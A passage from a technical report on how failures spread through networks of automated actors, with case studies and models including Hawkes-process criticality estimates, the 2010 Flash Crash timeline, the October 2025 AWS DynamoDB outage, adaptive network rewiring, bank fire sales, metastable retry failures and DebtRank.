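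They also reported that Hardiman and colleagues' fitting procedure sometimes stopped at the wrong solution. For March and April 2001, the best fit had an n of 0.08 instead of 1.11. But this can't be the whole explanation, because their own best fits with long windows still varied between about 0.8 and 1.1 after 2006.

Later work has mostly favoured values below 1. *The endo–exo problem in high frequency financial price fluctuations and rejecting criticality* (Wheatley, Wehrli and Sornette, 2019) rejects the hypothesis that the market is critical. *Scale-, Time- and Asset-Dependence of Hawkes Process Estimates* (Sornette, Wehrli and Wheatley, 2020) allows for outside changes in activity and finds that n is usually far from 1 and depends little on the window. Both papers share an author with the paper that made the original claim. The question is also still open in other markets. *Cross-product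 Modelling in Continuous Intraday Electricity Markets via Hawkes Processes* (2026) finds that electricity trading is close to critical in both calm and stressed periods.

Trading data may not be enough to determine who influences whom. Herrera-Marín (2026), in *Minimax and adaptive inference for branching ratios under long memory*, proves that very slow reactions are practically indistinguishable from outside events. Halving the error of an estimate normally takes about four times as much data, but with the kind of tail that Hardiman and colleagues found for long delays, halving the worst-case error would take a record about 19 times as long.

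The companion paper *Learning the exogenous rate but not the distance to criticality* (Herrera-Marín, 2026) offers a quick check for a record of N events. If N(1 − n)² is close to 1, the data can't show how far the market is from critical. For example, a million events with an estimated n of 0.999 give a value of 1, so the true n could easily be 0.9985, which would make the average cascade a third smaller. With an estimated n of 0.9, a million events give 10,000, which is well above 1.

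An estimate of n = 1 is therefore better treated as a warning about the model than as a property of the market, as *Packets, Transactions and Queues* (2026) also advises. Lee recommends reporting only the reactions within one or ten seconds, because the total depends on the analyst's assumptions about the baseline.

Even a reliable estimate of n would not show who influences whom. *Stochastic Modelling of High-frequency (HF) Crypto Limit Order Book (LOB)* (2026) estimates n at 0.75 for bitcoin, and Garcia Seuma found that each dollar of forced sales on Hyperliquid led to at most about 0.2 dollars of further forced sales. These figures are compatible because n covers every price change that tends to follow another, for any reason, while Garcia Seuma's figure covers a single known mechanism.

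### False edges and how to check for them

A hidden common driver can create false edges in all of these networks. On 18 September 2007, the Federal Reserve cut its interest rate to 4.75 percent when investors had expected 5 percent, and trading surged. Filimonov and Sornette note that a model with only an average daily pattern as its baseline will attribute much of that surge to traders reacting to one another. They left out days with scheduled economic announcements. An analyst can also add known drivers to the model, such as the time of day or the movement of the whole market, and see which edges remain. An unrelated outage at one firm allows a stronger check. If the firm's supposed followers keep trading as before, the edges to them were probably false.

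Coarse timestamps can make independent events look like reactions to one another. Filimonov and Sornette simulated seven independent events a second and assumed that the exchange sent them out in one-second bundles. When they spread each bundle over only a millisecond, as if the timestamps were that precise, the estimated n was 0.86 instead of 0. Spreading the events over the full second avoids this error. If the true precision is unknown, an analyst should repeat the fit with several intervals and distrust any edge that depends on the choice.

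Recording errors can remain even with more precise timestamps. The public US feed combines prices from more than a dozen exchanges, whose updates arrive at slightly different times. When a share's mid-price rises from 20.005 to 20.015 dollars, the feed may first show 20.010 for 0.6 milliseconds. A Hawkes model then counts one move as two, with the first triggering the second. Lee found that, in eight heavily traded shares, such brief states accounted for about half of all recorded changes in the best prices and roughly tripled the estimated number of reactions within one second. He removed the problem by counting a new price only if it lasted at least a millisecond.

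Testing many pairs produces some edges by chance. Suppose Challet and colleagues' method yields 30 groups. With three labels for each group, there are 9 × 30² = 8,100 combinations to test. If no group were related to any other, about 405 would still pass at the usual 5 percent level, and about one would pass even at 0.01 percent. The strict remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the 5 percent by the number of tests. Challet and colleagues instead limit the false discovery rate, the expected share of accepted edges that are false, to 5 percent. Musciotto and colleagues also control this rate. This approach finds more of the real edges than the Bonferroni correction does, but an analyst can't tell which accepted edges are false.

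Strategies may also change within the sample. When Filimonov and Sornette joined two simulated records with n at 0.5 and 0.3, the combined estimate was 0.8, higher than either. The remedy is to estimate the network in successive periods and test whether the edges from one period still help predict the next. Some habits last longer than others. *Beyond Profit Rankings* (2026) labelled wallets on the prediction market Polymarket by their behaviour in one week of October 2026. A week later, 89 percent of those labelled as frequent traders still fitted the label, compared with 35 percent of those labelled as buying at low prices.

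Challet and colleagues found that in the months before January 2014, the bank's clients merged into a single group with no lead-lag edges, and they had no simple explanation for it. Shorter periods would reveal such changes sooner but leave fewer trades for estimating each edge. A crash that lasts half an hour is shorter than one of their hourly time slices.

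## The order and speed of interactions

An analyst who combines an hour of messages or trades into a single network discards the order in which they happened. That order can determine whether a failure can spread and how quickly.

### Paths that exist only on a static map

A temporal network records when each interaction takes place. *Temporal Networks* (Holme and Saramäki, 2011) represents it as a list of contacts (i, j, t), each meaning that i and j interacted at time t. Contacts between automated actors usually have a direction, as when i sends a message to j.

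Suppose B sends C a message at second 1, and A sends B a message at second 2. An error in A's message can't reach C through these messages, because B has already written to C. A static map of the messages still shows a path from A through B to C, because it leaves out their order. If A had written to B first, the error could have reached C.

A time-respecting path is a chain of contacts in which each happens after the one before it. In a static network, a path from A to B and a path from B to C always combine into a path from A to C, but in a temporal network they do so only if the first path ends before the second begins. The spectral radius and Katz centrality count every chain of edges as a usable route, so they can overstate how far a failure will spread.

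Many failures can also be passed on only for a limited time. For example, an agent may forget a false claim before it next writes to anyone. An analyst can allow for this by counting a path only if each contact follows the previous one within a maximum waiting time τ. In one set of phone records that Holme and Saramäki describe, the share of people who could reach one another rose sharply when τ reached about two days. News would therefore have to stay worth repeating for about two days to reach most of them.

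A static map is good enough if its edges are always active or if failures spread much faster than the connections change. A loan between two banks exists all day, so a default can pass along it at any hour.

### How bursts change spreading

Suppose B sends C six messages an hour, so that the edge between them has the same weight however the messages are spaced. If they are evenly spaced and an error reaches B at a random moment, the next message goes out five minutes later on average. If B sends all six within the first minute of each hour, the average delay is about 29 minutes.

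Karsai and colleagues, whose work Holme and Saramäki review, simulated spreading on about 325 million phone calls. They then shuffled the times of the calls, which removed the bursts of calls but kept who called whom and how often. Spreading became faster, so the bursts had slowed it down. But Rocha and colleagues found that the real timing of sexual contacts arranged online made an epidemic spread faster. Holme and Saramäki could not explain the difference.

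Bursts are more dangerous for an actor that fails only when a lot arrives at once. Suppose a service can handle 10 requests a second and hold another 100 in a queue. If 600 requests arrive evenly over a minute, no queue forms. If the same 600 arrive evenly over ten seconds, the queue grows by 50 a second and is full after two seconds.

### The same contacts in a different order

Order can matter even when contacts are evenly spaced. Suppose A and D each send B ten messages, and B passes on each message at once, sending ten to C and ten to E. Every edge then has a weight of 10, regardless of which messages go to C and which to E. A's errors reach only C if B always writes to C after hearing from A and to E after hearing from D, but they reach both if B chooses at random.

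*Causality-Driven Slow-Down and Speed-Up of Diffusion in Non-Markovian Temporal Networks* (Scholtes, Wider and colleagues, 2013) keeps this information by building a second network from the first. Each node in the second network is an edge of the original, and each weight is a count of two-step paths. In the example with fixed recipients, the weight from "A to B" to "B to C" is 10, and the weight from "A to B" to "B to E" is 0.

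They then follow a random walker, which moves from node to node along these paths, and measure how long it takes until its starting point no longer affects where it is likely to be. They predict how the real order changes this time with the formula

S = ln|λ̃₂| / ln|λ₂|.

Here λ₂ is the second-largest eigenvalue, in absolute size, of the matrix of the walker's moves, and λ̃₂ is the same quantity if each step does not depend on the one before. An eigenvalue closer to 1 means slower spreading. For example, if λ̃₂ is 0.8 and λ₂ is 0.95, S is about 4.3, so spreading takes about 4.3 times as long as it would on the static network.

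| Contacts | S in simulations | S from the formula |
|---|---|---|
| Students and staff at a university | 7.68 | 7.77 |
| Patients and staff in a hospital | 5.63 | 5.75 |
| Emails in a company | 2.93 | 3.01 |
| Ants in a colony | 2.11 | 2.05 |
| US airline journeys | 0.96 | 0.93 |
| London Underground journeys | 0.25 | 0.23 |

The order of contacts slowed spreading more than sevenfold at the university and made it four times as fast on the Underground. The simulations used only two-step paths, as the formula does, so the close match between the columns supports the formula but not the assumption behind it. A random walker is also in only one place at a time, whereas an error can travel along several edges at once. The results show that order can have a large effect, but the measured factors do not carry over directly to cascades.

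### The Flash Crash of 6 May 2010

The Flash Crash shows what an ordered record adds in a real cascade. The timeline below draws on the US regulators' report, as quoted at length in *The Flash Crash* (Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues) and FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators*. The figures on standing buy orders come mostly from *Market Participants and the May 6 Flash Crash* (Berman, 2010), a speech by a Securities and Exchange Commission staff member. The crash began in the E-mini S&P 500 futures contract.

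| Eastern time | Event |
|---|---|
| Morning | Standing orders to buy cover about 100,000 E-mini contracts |
| 2:30 p.m. | They cover fewer than 50,000 and begin to shrink faster |
| 2:32 | A mutual fund group's program starts to sell 75,000 contracts, worth $4.1 billion |
| 2:40 | Standing buy orders cover about 15,000 contracts |
| 2:41–2:44 | The E-mini falls about 3 percent, and arbitrage firms buy it while selling shares, which lowers share prices too |
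| 2:45:13–2:45:27 | High-frequency traders trade 27,000 contracts, 49 percent of the volume, but add only about 200 to their holdings |
| 2:45:28 | Buy orders cover fewer than 1,050 contracts, and the exchange pauses trading for five seconds |
| 2:45:33 | Trading resumes, and the E-mini soon begins to recover |
| Until 3:00 | Many individual shares and funds keep falling, some to a penny |
| 3:08 | Most prices are back near their earlier levels |

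The selling program aimed to make up 9 percent of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price. When high-frequency traders passed contracts back and forth, they raised the volume and therefore the program's target. A full minute of trading at the pace seen at 2:45:13 would have raised the target to about 20,000 contracts, up from the program's earlier average of 2,700 a minute. MarketWatch's *SEC, CFTC blame algorithm for flash crash* (2010) reports that the same seller had once taken more than five hours to sell 75,000 contracts. On 6 May it took about 20 minutes. The comparison suggests that the speed of the sale mattered as well as its size, although the market was also unusually volatile that day.

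The seller sold about 35,000 contracts while the price fell and another 40,000 mostly while it recovered. A static trading network would show only the total of 75,000. The sale alone therefore can't explain the crash, because an explanation also needs the state of the market at each moment, including how many buyers were left.

Arbitrage links the E-mini and shares in both directions, so a static edge between them is compatible with a crash that starts in either market. Berman reports that buyers disappeared from the E-mini first and from the stock market later. The shortage of buyers in the stock market therefore can't have caused the one in the E-mini, but the order alone doesn't prove that the E-mini shortage caused the one in the stock market.

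In interviews, many trading firms told investigators that they had stopped trading because prices were moving too fast or because they had reached their risk limits. Some couldn't tell whether the prices were real or a data error. Shares in Procter & Gamble were down 23 percent one minute and 36 percent the next, then rose more than 25 percent within five minutes.

Kirilenko and colleagues had account-level data on all E-mini trading that day and on the three days before. Among more than 15,000 accounts, they identified those that bought and sold all day while holding few contracts. They classified the 16 busiest of these as high-frequency traders and the others as market makers. The two groups together never held more than 6,000 contracts, far too few to absorb the sale.

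As prices fell, the second-by-second relationship between price changes and traders' holdings changed for the market makers but stayed much the same as on earlier days for the high-frequency traders. The fall lasted only 808 seconds, so the test may have missed a small change among the high-frequency traders. Even so, the result suggests that they did not need to adapt for the crash to happen. They were following much the same rule as before when they sold about 2,000 contracts shortly before the pause, while the price dropped further.

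Berman describes 17 high-frequency firms in the stock market that moved from neutral to net selling in the 15 minutes before 2:45. This doesn't contradict the E-mini result, because a firm following a fixed rule such as "sell when the price falls" also sells more in a crash.

Later studies listed by Kirilenko and colleagues disagree about the cause. The data company Nanex argues that the large seller never placed orders that would execute immediately, which would make it harder to blame for pushing the price down. Menkveld and Yueshen found that half of its orders were market orders, which do execute immediately. They also argue that the arbitrage link between the E-mini and the main S&P 500 fund may have broken down, cutting sellers off from buyers in the stock market. Easley, López de Prado and O'Hara found abnormal trading patterns hours before the sale began, which suggests that the market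 was already fragile. The timeline fits more than one of these explanations.

### Price spikes too fast for people

Some crashes and spikes are over before a person could react. In *Financial black swans driven by ultrafast machine ecology* (2012), Johnson and colleagues counted 18,520 of them in US shares between 2006 and 2011. To count as a crash, a price had to fall at least ten times in a row and by at least 0.8 percent in total within 1.5 seconds, according to *Modeling systemic risks in financial markets* (2013). Johnson and colleagues argue that markets switch abruptly to an all-machine phase on very short timescales, with frequent crashes lasting less than 650 milliseconds and spikes lasting less than 950 milliseconds.

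The speed of a price change isn't enough to determine whether a person or a machine caused it. A person can place one very large order, which an exchange fills at worse and worse prices within milliseconds. *Ultrafast Extreme Events* (2025) also considers human traders as a possible cause of such rapid changes. It compares 2007 and 2008 with 2014 and 2021, by which time machines did almost all the trading.

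Brogaard, Carrion and colleagues (2018), in *High frequency trading and extreme price movements*, used data that identify high-frequency traders. They found that these traders usually supplied liquidity during extreme moves in a single share, taking the other side of other people's urgent trades. When several shares had extreme moves at once, the traders demanded more liquidity than they supplied. There was little evidence that the traders caused the moves.

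The timing of price moves matters as well as their number. One possible reason is that a firm's risk limit covers all its positions, so the firm can absorb a fall in one share but has to reduce them when several shares fall together. If so, ten separate crashes would be poor evidence of what happens when ten shares crash at once.

Brogaard and colleagues used data from only 2008 and 2009, and their finding for single shares is disputed. Desagre, Laly and colleagues (2019) studied 74 Nasdaq shares from 2008 to 2010 and found that high-frequency traders significantly worsened extreme price moves lasting 1.5 seconds, while slower traders helped prices recover. The difference in time windows could explain some of the disagreement, since a program may sell in the first second of a fall and buy in the next nine.

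### The Amazon Web Services outage of October 2025

Software that doesn't trade can also fail because of the order in which it acts. On the night of 19–20 October 2025, DynamoDB, a database service that Amazon Web Services (AWS) rents to other organisations, became unreachable in AWS's Northern Virginia data centres. AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* (2025) traces the failure to the automation that manages the database's entry in DNS, the system that translates internet names into network addresses.

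One program, the Planner, regularly produced new lists of addresses, called plans. Three copies of another program, the Enactor, independently put the latest plan into DNS. AWS ran three so that the system would keep working if one failed. The outage happened in five steps.

1. One Enactor checked that its plan was newer than the one in use and began to apply it, but ran into unusually long delays.
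2. The Planner meanwhile produced many newer plans, and a second Enactor quickly applied one of them everywhere.
3. The second Enactor started a clean-up to delete plans much older than its own.
4. At the same time, the first Enactor reached DynamoDB's main address record and replaced the new plan with its old one. Its check was out of date by then, and it did not check again.
5. The clean-up deleted the old plan, which was now in use, and the record lost all its addresses.

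The deletion also stopped every Enactor from making further updates, so engineers had to repair the record by hand. The same components could have taken the same three actions without harm.

| Order of actions on the record | Result |
|---|---|
| Write old plan, write new plan, delete old plan | The record contains the new addresses |
| Write new plan, write old plan, delete old plan | The record is empty |

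A static map would show two Enactors connected to one record in both cases. A second check just before the write would have made the failure less likely. To rule it out, the program would have to check and write in a single step that no other copy could interrupt.

The record became empty at 11:48 p.m. Pacific time, and programs could no longer open new connections to the DynamoDB database. One of these programs managed the physical machines behind EC2, the service that rents out virtual servers. It checked each machine every few minutes but could not do so without DynamoDB, and a machine that missed its checks became unavailable for new servers. Servers that were already running kept working. The edge from DynamoDB to EC2 was therefore active only when someone launched or changed a server, so the harm to a customer depended partly on when that customer needed a new server.

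Engineers restored the addresses at 2:25 a.m. The manager then had so many machines to re-register that attempts expired before it could finish them, and the overload sustained itself after the original fault was fixed. Engineers limited incoming requests and restarted parts of the manager, and by 5:28 it had registered every machine.

New servers could now start, but a backlog delayed their network settings. Load balancers, which distribute traffic among servers, put some of them into service before the settings arrived. Automatic health checks failed, succeeded and failed again, so the system removed working capacity. The connection errors stopped after engineers turned off this automatic removal at 9:36 a.m. Most services had recovered by 2:20 p.m.

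The load balancers began to fail at 5:30 a.m., about three hours after DynamoDB had recovered. A snapshot of the system at that time would have shown a healthy database and failing load balancers, with no sign that the database's earlier failure had led to the load balancer failures. The time-respecting path from the database to the load balancers ran through two backlogs, and the effects of the database failure persisted in each for hours.

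Topology does explain why some users of Redshift, another AWS database, couldn't run queries in any region of the world during the outage. A defect made Redshift depend on a sign-in service in Northern Virginia.

### What investigators need to record

From a log of changes to the DNS record, an investigator could tell that an old plan had replaced a new one, but not why the check had allowed it. To explain that, the investigator would also need to know when the Enactor made its check and which version was in use at that moment. Holme and Saramäki describe a measure from distributed computing of how old one actor's information about another is. If φ is the latest time from which information about j can have reached i by time t, then i's information about j is at least t − φ old. The first Enactor acted on information that was too old, and an investigator can find this in a log only if each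 action is recorded with the input it was based on.

Investigators also need clocks that differ by less than the fastest reaction time they want to study. Suppose one exchange's clock is 3 milliseconds ahead of another's. If a program at the second exchange reacts 2 milliseconds after a trade at the first, the combined log shows the reaction 1 millisecond before the trade. Investigators testing which events predict others would then get the direction backwards.

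Numbering events can preserve their order when clocks are imprecise. The E-mini data that Kirilenko and colleagues used give times only to the second, but the exchange numbered every trade, so the order within each second is certain. This works because all E-mini trading takes place on one exchange. Shares trade on many exchanges, and Berman says it took three months to combine their records. Experts warned the investigators that events couldn't be reconstructed to the millisecond, so the investigators generally worked minute by minute.

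Delays between an event and its publication cause further errors. *To slow, or not to slow?* (2017) plots half a second of trades from several US exchanges. Trades that happened one after another appeared in the system-wide record at the same moment, so an analyst who uses publication times cannot tell their order.

Records of completed trades also leave out cancelled orders. Kirilenko and colleagues therefore couldn't tell whether high-frequency traders were reacting to changes in other traders' orders or to private information. A record of public orders can also mislead if it covers only those near the current price. On 6 May, orders near the current price stayed stable for most of the afternoon while the total number of buy orders was shrinking.

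### What pauses change

The pause at 2:45:28 came from a rule for stop orders, which sell automatically once the price falls to a set level. If a chain of them would move the E-mini by more than 6 index points, or roughly half a percent, the exchange halts trading for five seconds. Traders can still place, change and cancel orders, but no trades occur until the exchange reopens with an auction. This gives buyers who are slower than the sellers time to place orders before the next price is set.

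The pause changed neither the selling program's rule nor the connections between traders, yet the E-mini stabilised with more than half of the large sale still to come. This is good evidence that timing mattered, but the price might have recovered anyway, and there is no equivalent market without a pause to compare it with.

The pause also didn't protect individual shares, many of which fell furthest after it. Berman explains that trading firms had their own pauses, which began at different times and under different conditions, so some buyers had left while sell orders were still arriving. US regulators responded with a common rule that paused trading in a share on every exchange if its price moved 10 percent within five minutes. This rule can't stop the events that Johnson and colleagues counted, because a fall of 0.8 percent is too small to trigger it.

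A pause helps if the problem expires during it, but can cause further failures if work accumulates. If agents forget a false claim after ten minutes, stopping all their messages for longer than that stops the claim from spreading. But the interruption at AWS made machines lose their registrations and created a backlog that caused the next failure. A system that accumulates a backlog has to restart gradually. AWS said it would limit new work according to the length of the queue, and cap how much capacity a load balancer can remove when health checks fail.

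## When actors adapt and rewire their connections

Actors adapt when they change their connections or decision rules in response to actual or expected events. During the AWS outage, load balancers removed working servers because automatic health checks had failed, so the failure changed the network through which it was spreading. Even a record that lists every event of one cascade in the correct order doesn't show which connections the actors would have kept after a different shock.

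### Three kinds of adaptation

- An actor can cut or add links during a cascade, as a load balancer does when it stops sending traffic to a server.
- An actor can keep its links but change its response rule. In the Flash Crash, market makers reacted to falling prices differently from the way they had on earlier days.
- An actor can choose its links before anything goes wrong, in expectation of trouble. For example, a company may pay for a second cloud provider.

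A program can change its links without any change to its code. An analyst with a load balancer's code can work out in advance when it will drop a server, but nobody could have predicted from code when AWS engineers would turn the automatic removal off.

### The argument against static maps

A static map records the links and their weights before a shock. The argument that such a map can't explain a cascade has three premises.

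1. The outcome depends on the links and response rules in force while the cascade spreads.
2. Actors change both in response to trouble.
3. They change them at least as fast as the cascade moves.

The first premise is hard to dispute, although the dependence can be weak. In the example of three language-model agents, an error that passed along each link with probability 0.1 died out in both a ring and a fully linked group, so rewiring one into the other would have made no difference.

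The usual reply to the second premise, that contracts and code often can't change in time, works well for defaults on existing loans. A bank can't cancel a loan because the borrower suddenly looks weak, and a lending protocol sells collateral regardless of what its users now want. But a lender can refuse to renew an overnight loan the next morning, a borrower can add collateral, and buyers can leave the market. Some code is also designed to change connections, and automation makes those changes faster.

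The third premise can be true of only some actors in a cascade. High-frequency traders seem to have kept the same rule during the Flash Crash, while other firms stopped trading. The AWS outage lasted more than 14 hours, which gave engineers time to limit requests and restart programs.

Even if all three premises hold, they only rule out using a map by itself. An analyst who knows how actors rewire can add that rule to the model. Links that actors choose before a shock raise a different problem. They are already on the map when the shock arrives, so the map may explain the outcome well. But it is a poor guide to what would happen if the actors were safer or better informed, because they would have chosen different links.

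### Healthy nodes that drop infected neighbours

*Epidemic dynamics on an adaptive network* (Gross, Dommar D'Lima and Blasius, 2006) adds a rewiring rule to a standard model of disease. At each step, an infected node infects each healthy neighbour with probability p and recovers with probability r. A recovered node can catch the infection again. With probability w, a healthy node replaces its link to an infected neighbour with a link to a randomly chosen healthy node, so the total number of links stays the same.

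Without rewiring, one infected node in a random network with mean degree ⟨k⟩ infects p⟨k⟩/r others on average. With rewiring, it keeps losing links, and after t steps it has about ⟨k⟩e^(−wt) left. Adding up the infections it causes over a typical illness of 1/r steps, and setting the total to 1, gives the infection probability above which a new infection can spread:

p* = w / [⟨k⟩(1 − e^(−w/r))].

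In the simulations by Gross and colleagues, ⟨k⟩ was 20 and r was 0.002, so the threshold without rewiring is 0.0001. The threshold rises tenfold, to 0.001, if w is 0.02, which is ten times the recovery rate. If w is a tenth of the recovery rate, the threshold rises by only 5 percent, so a static map would be nearly right.

The formula treats every infection as equally long. In the model their lengths vary at random, and the full equations give a threshold of (r + w)/⟨k⟩, or 0.0011 for w = 0.02. Setting the rates of change in those equations to zero also shows which infection probability keeps a share i of the nodes infected:

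p = [r/(1 − i) + w(1 − i)] / (⟨k⟩ − i).

| Share of nodes infected | p needed without rewiring | p needed with w = 0.02 |
|---|---|---|
| Close to 0 | 0.00010 | 0.00110 |
| 25% | 0.00014 | 0.00089 |
| 50% | 0.00021 | 0.00072 |
| 68% | 0.00032 | 0.00065 |
| 83% | 0.00061 | 0.00079 |
| 90% | 0.00105 | 0.00115 |

Without rewiring, a larger outbreak always needs a higher p, so each value of p leads to one outcome. With rewiring, the required p first falls and then rises as outbreak size increases, so some values of p have two stable outcomes. At p = 0.0008, an infection that starts at a few nodes dies out, but one that has already reached most of the network persists in about 83 percent of it. The threshold between these outcomes is roughly 38 percent infected, though it also depends on how the links are arranged. Without rewiring, about 87 percent of the network would be infected at the same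 p, so rewiring does very little to shrink an established infection, although it does a lot to prevent one.

When a healthy node drops its link to an infected node, it links to another healthy node instead, so healthy nodes become better connected. If rewiring alone separated healthy nodes from infected ones when 40 percent of nodes were infected, healthy nodes would have 28 links on average and infected nodes 8. If a healthy node with many links then became infected, it could infect many others before they dropped it. While infections are rare, few links have moved, so the protective effect of dropping infected nodes dominates.

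Gross and colleagues reported two stable outcomes at every rewiring rate above zero. *Characterising Steady-State Topologies of SIS Dynamics on Adaptive Networks* (2012) instead finds that two stable outcomes require a minimum rewiring rate, equal to the recovery rate. The earlier simulations could easily have missed this minimum because they used a recovery rate of 0.002 and rewiring rates of up to 0.6. The minimum quantifies the third premise, at least in this model, because slower rewiring shifts the threshold without creating a second stable outcome.

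Other researchers reproduced the main result with a different simulation method and found similar thresholds (*Simulation algorithms for Markovian and non-Markovian epidemics*, 2023). *Adaptive networks* (2010) adds that slowly reducing the rewiring rate doesn't bring back the original network, so a map of the network made before an outbreak may remain out of date after the rewiring stops.

The model assumes that infected nodes are always detectable by their healthy neighbours, but a software agent that repeats a false claim may look normal. The model also leaves out the load that links carry. When Microsoft's system moved traffic from failed servers to healthy ones, it increased the load on the healthy servers, so the rewiring did harm from the start.

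### Links chosen in expectation of contagion

Actors that expect contagion can limit it by choosing their partners carefully. Erol and Vohra (2014), in *Network Formation and Systemic Risk*, studied a game in which any two actors can form a partnership. Each partnership independently succeeds with probability α, giving both partners one unit of profit. If even one fails, everyone connected to it, directly or through others, pulls out and earns nothing.

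An actor with d partners, in a connected group with e partnerships, therefore expects a profit of d × α^e. For a given number of partners, the safest group is one in which everyone is linked to everyone else and to nobody outside, because it contains the fewest partnerships that could go wrong. Such a group has d + 1 members and d(d + 1)/2 partnerships, so the expected profit is

U(d) = d × α^(d(d+1)/2).

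Each extra partner adds profit and risk. The table shows the most profitable groups for 12 actors.

| Chance α that a partnership turns out well | Group size | Chance that a given actor fails | Chance that all 12 fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 4 | 47% | 10% |
| 0.96 | 6 | 46% | 21% |
| 0.992 | 12 | 41% | 41% |
| 0.999 | 12 | 6% | 6% |

As partnerships become safer, the actors form larger groups, and the chance of total failure rises from 10 to 41 percent. It falls only once all the actors are linked and the groups can't grow further. An analyst who kept the groups of four on the map and raised α to 0.992 would have predicted about a 0.01 percent chance of total failure.

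Erol and Vohra prove that these groups also give the highest total profit. An actor that adds a risky link bears the consequences, because any failure in its group reaches it. If contagion is weak, actors pay less attention to the harm they cause further away, and in large networks they form almost twice as many links as would be best for them collectively. *Systemic Risk in Endogenous Financial Networks* also finds that banks ignore the effects of their loans on banks they don't deal with, so they may lend too much. Both papers explain the network as a result of incentives, but they disagree about how much harm those incentives do.

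Actors' expectations also make a common cause harder to identify. In Erol and Vohra's model, actors link to everyone when they expect one shared shock to ruin all partnerships at once, because cutting links would not protect them. An investigator who found this dense network after a collapse might blame the links for spreading the failure, even though the shared shock caused it.

### Banks that withdraw because they can't see the network

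The same contracts can lead to very different outcomes depending on what the actors know about them. *Fire Sales in a Model of Complexity* (Caballero and Simsek, 2013) models a ring of banks in which each has lent to the next. One bank unexpectedly has to make a large payment. Every bank knows which bank owes it money, but not how the rest of the ring is ordered.

Suppose 20 banks each have 0.4 in cash and older assets worth 0.6. A bank can raise 1.0 if the assets sell at full value, but only 0.7 if a fire sale halves their price. A bank that can't cover its loss fails and passes the uncovered part to its lender. Banks that might be hit hold cash and sell assets instead of buying them.

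| Unexpected payment | If banks know the whole ring | If each knows only its own borrower |
|---|---|---|
| 1.3 | 1 fails, 2 withdraw | 1 fails, 2 withdraw |
| 1.8 | 1 fails, 2 withdraw | The same, or 2 fail and all 20 withdraw |
| 2.2 | 2 fail, 3 withdraw | 3 fail, all 20 withdraw |

With a payment of 2.2, the loss reaches the bank two steps from the one in trouble. Most banks don't know whether they are in that position, and in this model they prepare for the worst case, so they all withdraw. With no buyers left, the price of the assets collapses, each failing bank can absorb less, and the loss spreads further. A payment between 1.4 and 2 can lead to a fire sale or not, depending on whether banks expect one.

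The table's last two columns describe the same network of debts. A static map would correctly show that few banks can fail from direct losses, but it would miss the 17 others that withdraw at a payment of 2.2. Caballero and Simsek stress that the shock must be one that banks did not foresee or could not easily insure against. Their assumption that banks prepare for the worst case is also strong, but it is close to how some automated risk controls work. In the Flash Crash, trading firms stopped trading when they couldn't tell whether prices were real.

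### Retries that outlast their trigger

Cloud services can stay overloaded long after the original problem has gone. *Metastable failures in distributed systems* (Bronson et al., 2021) named this pattern and offered a common framework for outages that look different. Brooker (2021) welcomed the paper on his blog but thought it overstated its novelty, since control engineers, health-care researchers and others already knew about the pattern.

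Suppose a server can answer 1,000 requests a second and normally receives 600. It answers them in order of arrival. A client that gets no answer within two seconds tries again, up to three attempts in all.

A burst of traffic now raises the load to 1,600 requests a second, so the queue grows by 600 a second. If the burst lasts two seconds, the queue reaches 1,200 requests, nobody waits more than 1.2 seconds, and the queue clears within three seconds of the burst ending. If the burst lasts ten seconds, the queue passes 2,000 and every new request waits longer than two seconds. The server then spends its time answering clients that have given up. When the burst ends, clients still send each of their 600 requests a second three times, which makes 1,800 a second. The queue keeps growing, and the server runs at full capacity but does almost no useful work.

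Huang, Magnusson and colleagues (2022), in *Metastable Failures in the Wild*, give a formula for the load below which a system always recovers once the trigger is gone:

stable load = normal capacity / (largest increase in load × largest loss of capacity).

Both terms in the denominator are multipliers. Here, retries can triple the load and capacity doesn't change, so the stable load is 1,000/3, or about 333 requests a second. Once the failure has set in, the operator has to turn away nearly half the normal traffic for the server to recover, even though the server handled all of it before the burst. Allowing only two attempts would raise the stable load to 500, which is still too low. With no retries, the server would recover by itself.

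Huang and colleagues searched hundreds of public incident reports and studied 22 such failures at 11 organisations. Retries sustained more than half of them, and engineers reduced the load directly in more than 55 percent of cases. At least four of 15 major AWS outages in the previous decade were failures of this kind. Public reports cover mostly severe outages and often leave out details, so these shares don't show how common such failures are in ordinary operation.

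A map drawn on a quiet day would give the connection from the clients to the server a weight of 600 requests a second. During the failure, the connection carries 1,800 requests a second, although nobody has changed a link or a line of code. Because the weight depends on the state of the system, this change has the same effect on the map as adaptation, though it isn't adaptation in the strict sense.

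Farahbakhsh, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Metastable Faults and Failures*, separate the contributions of structure and behaviour. They define a fault as a cycle of interactions in which each component's attempt to recover disturbs another component. A fault leads to failure only if the system's scheduling, which decides what runs when, keeps favouring those disturbances. In their simulation, a server that can handle 35 requests per step receives 30 new ones, and clients retry every four steps. The server recovers from a small surge, but a larger one leaves a backlog that grows without limit.

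They argue that serving new requests before retries can eliminate this failure. It would also work in the example of 600 requests a second, since the server could answer every new request immediately and clients would have no reason to retry. Topology shows where such a failure is possible, but whether it happens depends on the scheduling rule, since the links and the number of new requests would be the same in both cases.

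Farahbakhsh and colleagues also studied a symptom other than overload. In an incident at a large gaming platform, the number of active servers kept rising and falling.

Because the rules are in code, engineers can calculate some of these risks before an outage. *Modeling Metastability* (Haeberlen, 2025) sketches a simple model that predicts whether a system can get stuck in this way. *Analyzing Metastable Failures* (Isaacs, Alvaro and colleagues, 2025) combines queueing models with more detailed simulations to find the conditions that make a service vulnerable. Both support the reply that fixed code makes behaviour predictable, provided the model includes how the system responds to failure as well as the normal flow of requests.

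### Publishing DebtRank changes the network it measures

Actors can change their links in response to a measure of systemic importance. *DebtRank-transparency* (Thurner and Poledna, 2013) simulated 100 banks that lend to firms and borrow from one another when they run short of cash. In the normal version, a bank asks potential lenders in random order. In the transparent version, it can see every bank's DebtRank and must ask the least systemically important lender first.

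The rule is aimed at lenders because a lender loses its money if the borrower fails, and may then fail too. If the lender's failure would do great damage, borrowing from it makes the borrower more dangerous as well. Under the rule, the most dangerous banks find few borrowers until they have repaid some of their own debts.

| Order in which a bank asks lenders | Largest cascade among 100 banks | Largest losses |
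|---|---|---|
| Random | Up to 80 banks | Well above 50 units in rare cases |
| By DebtRank, updated at each step | 40 banks | Below 50 units |
| By DebtRank, updated after each loan | About 30 banks | Below 40 units |

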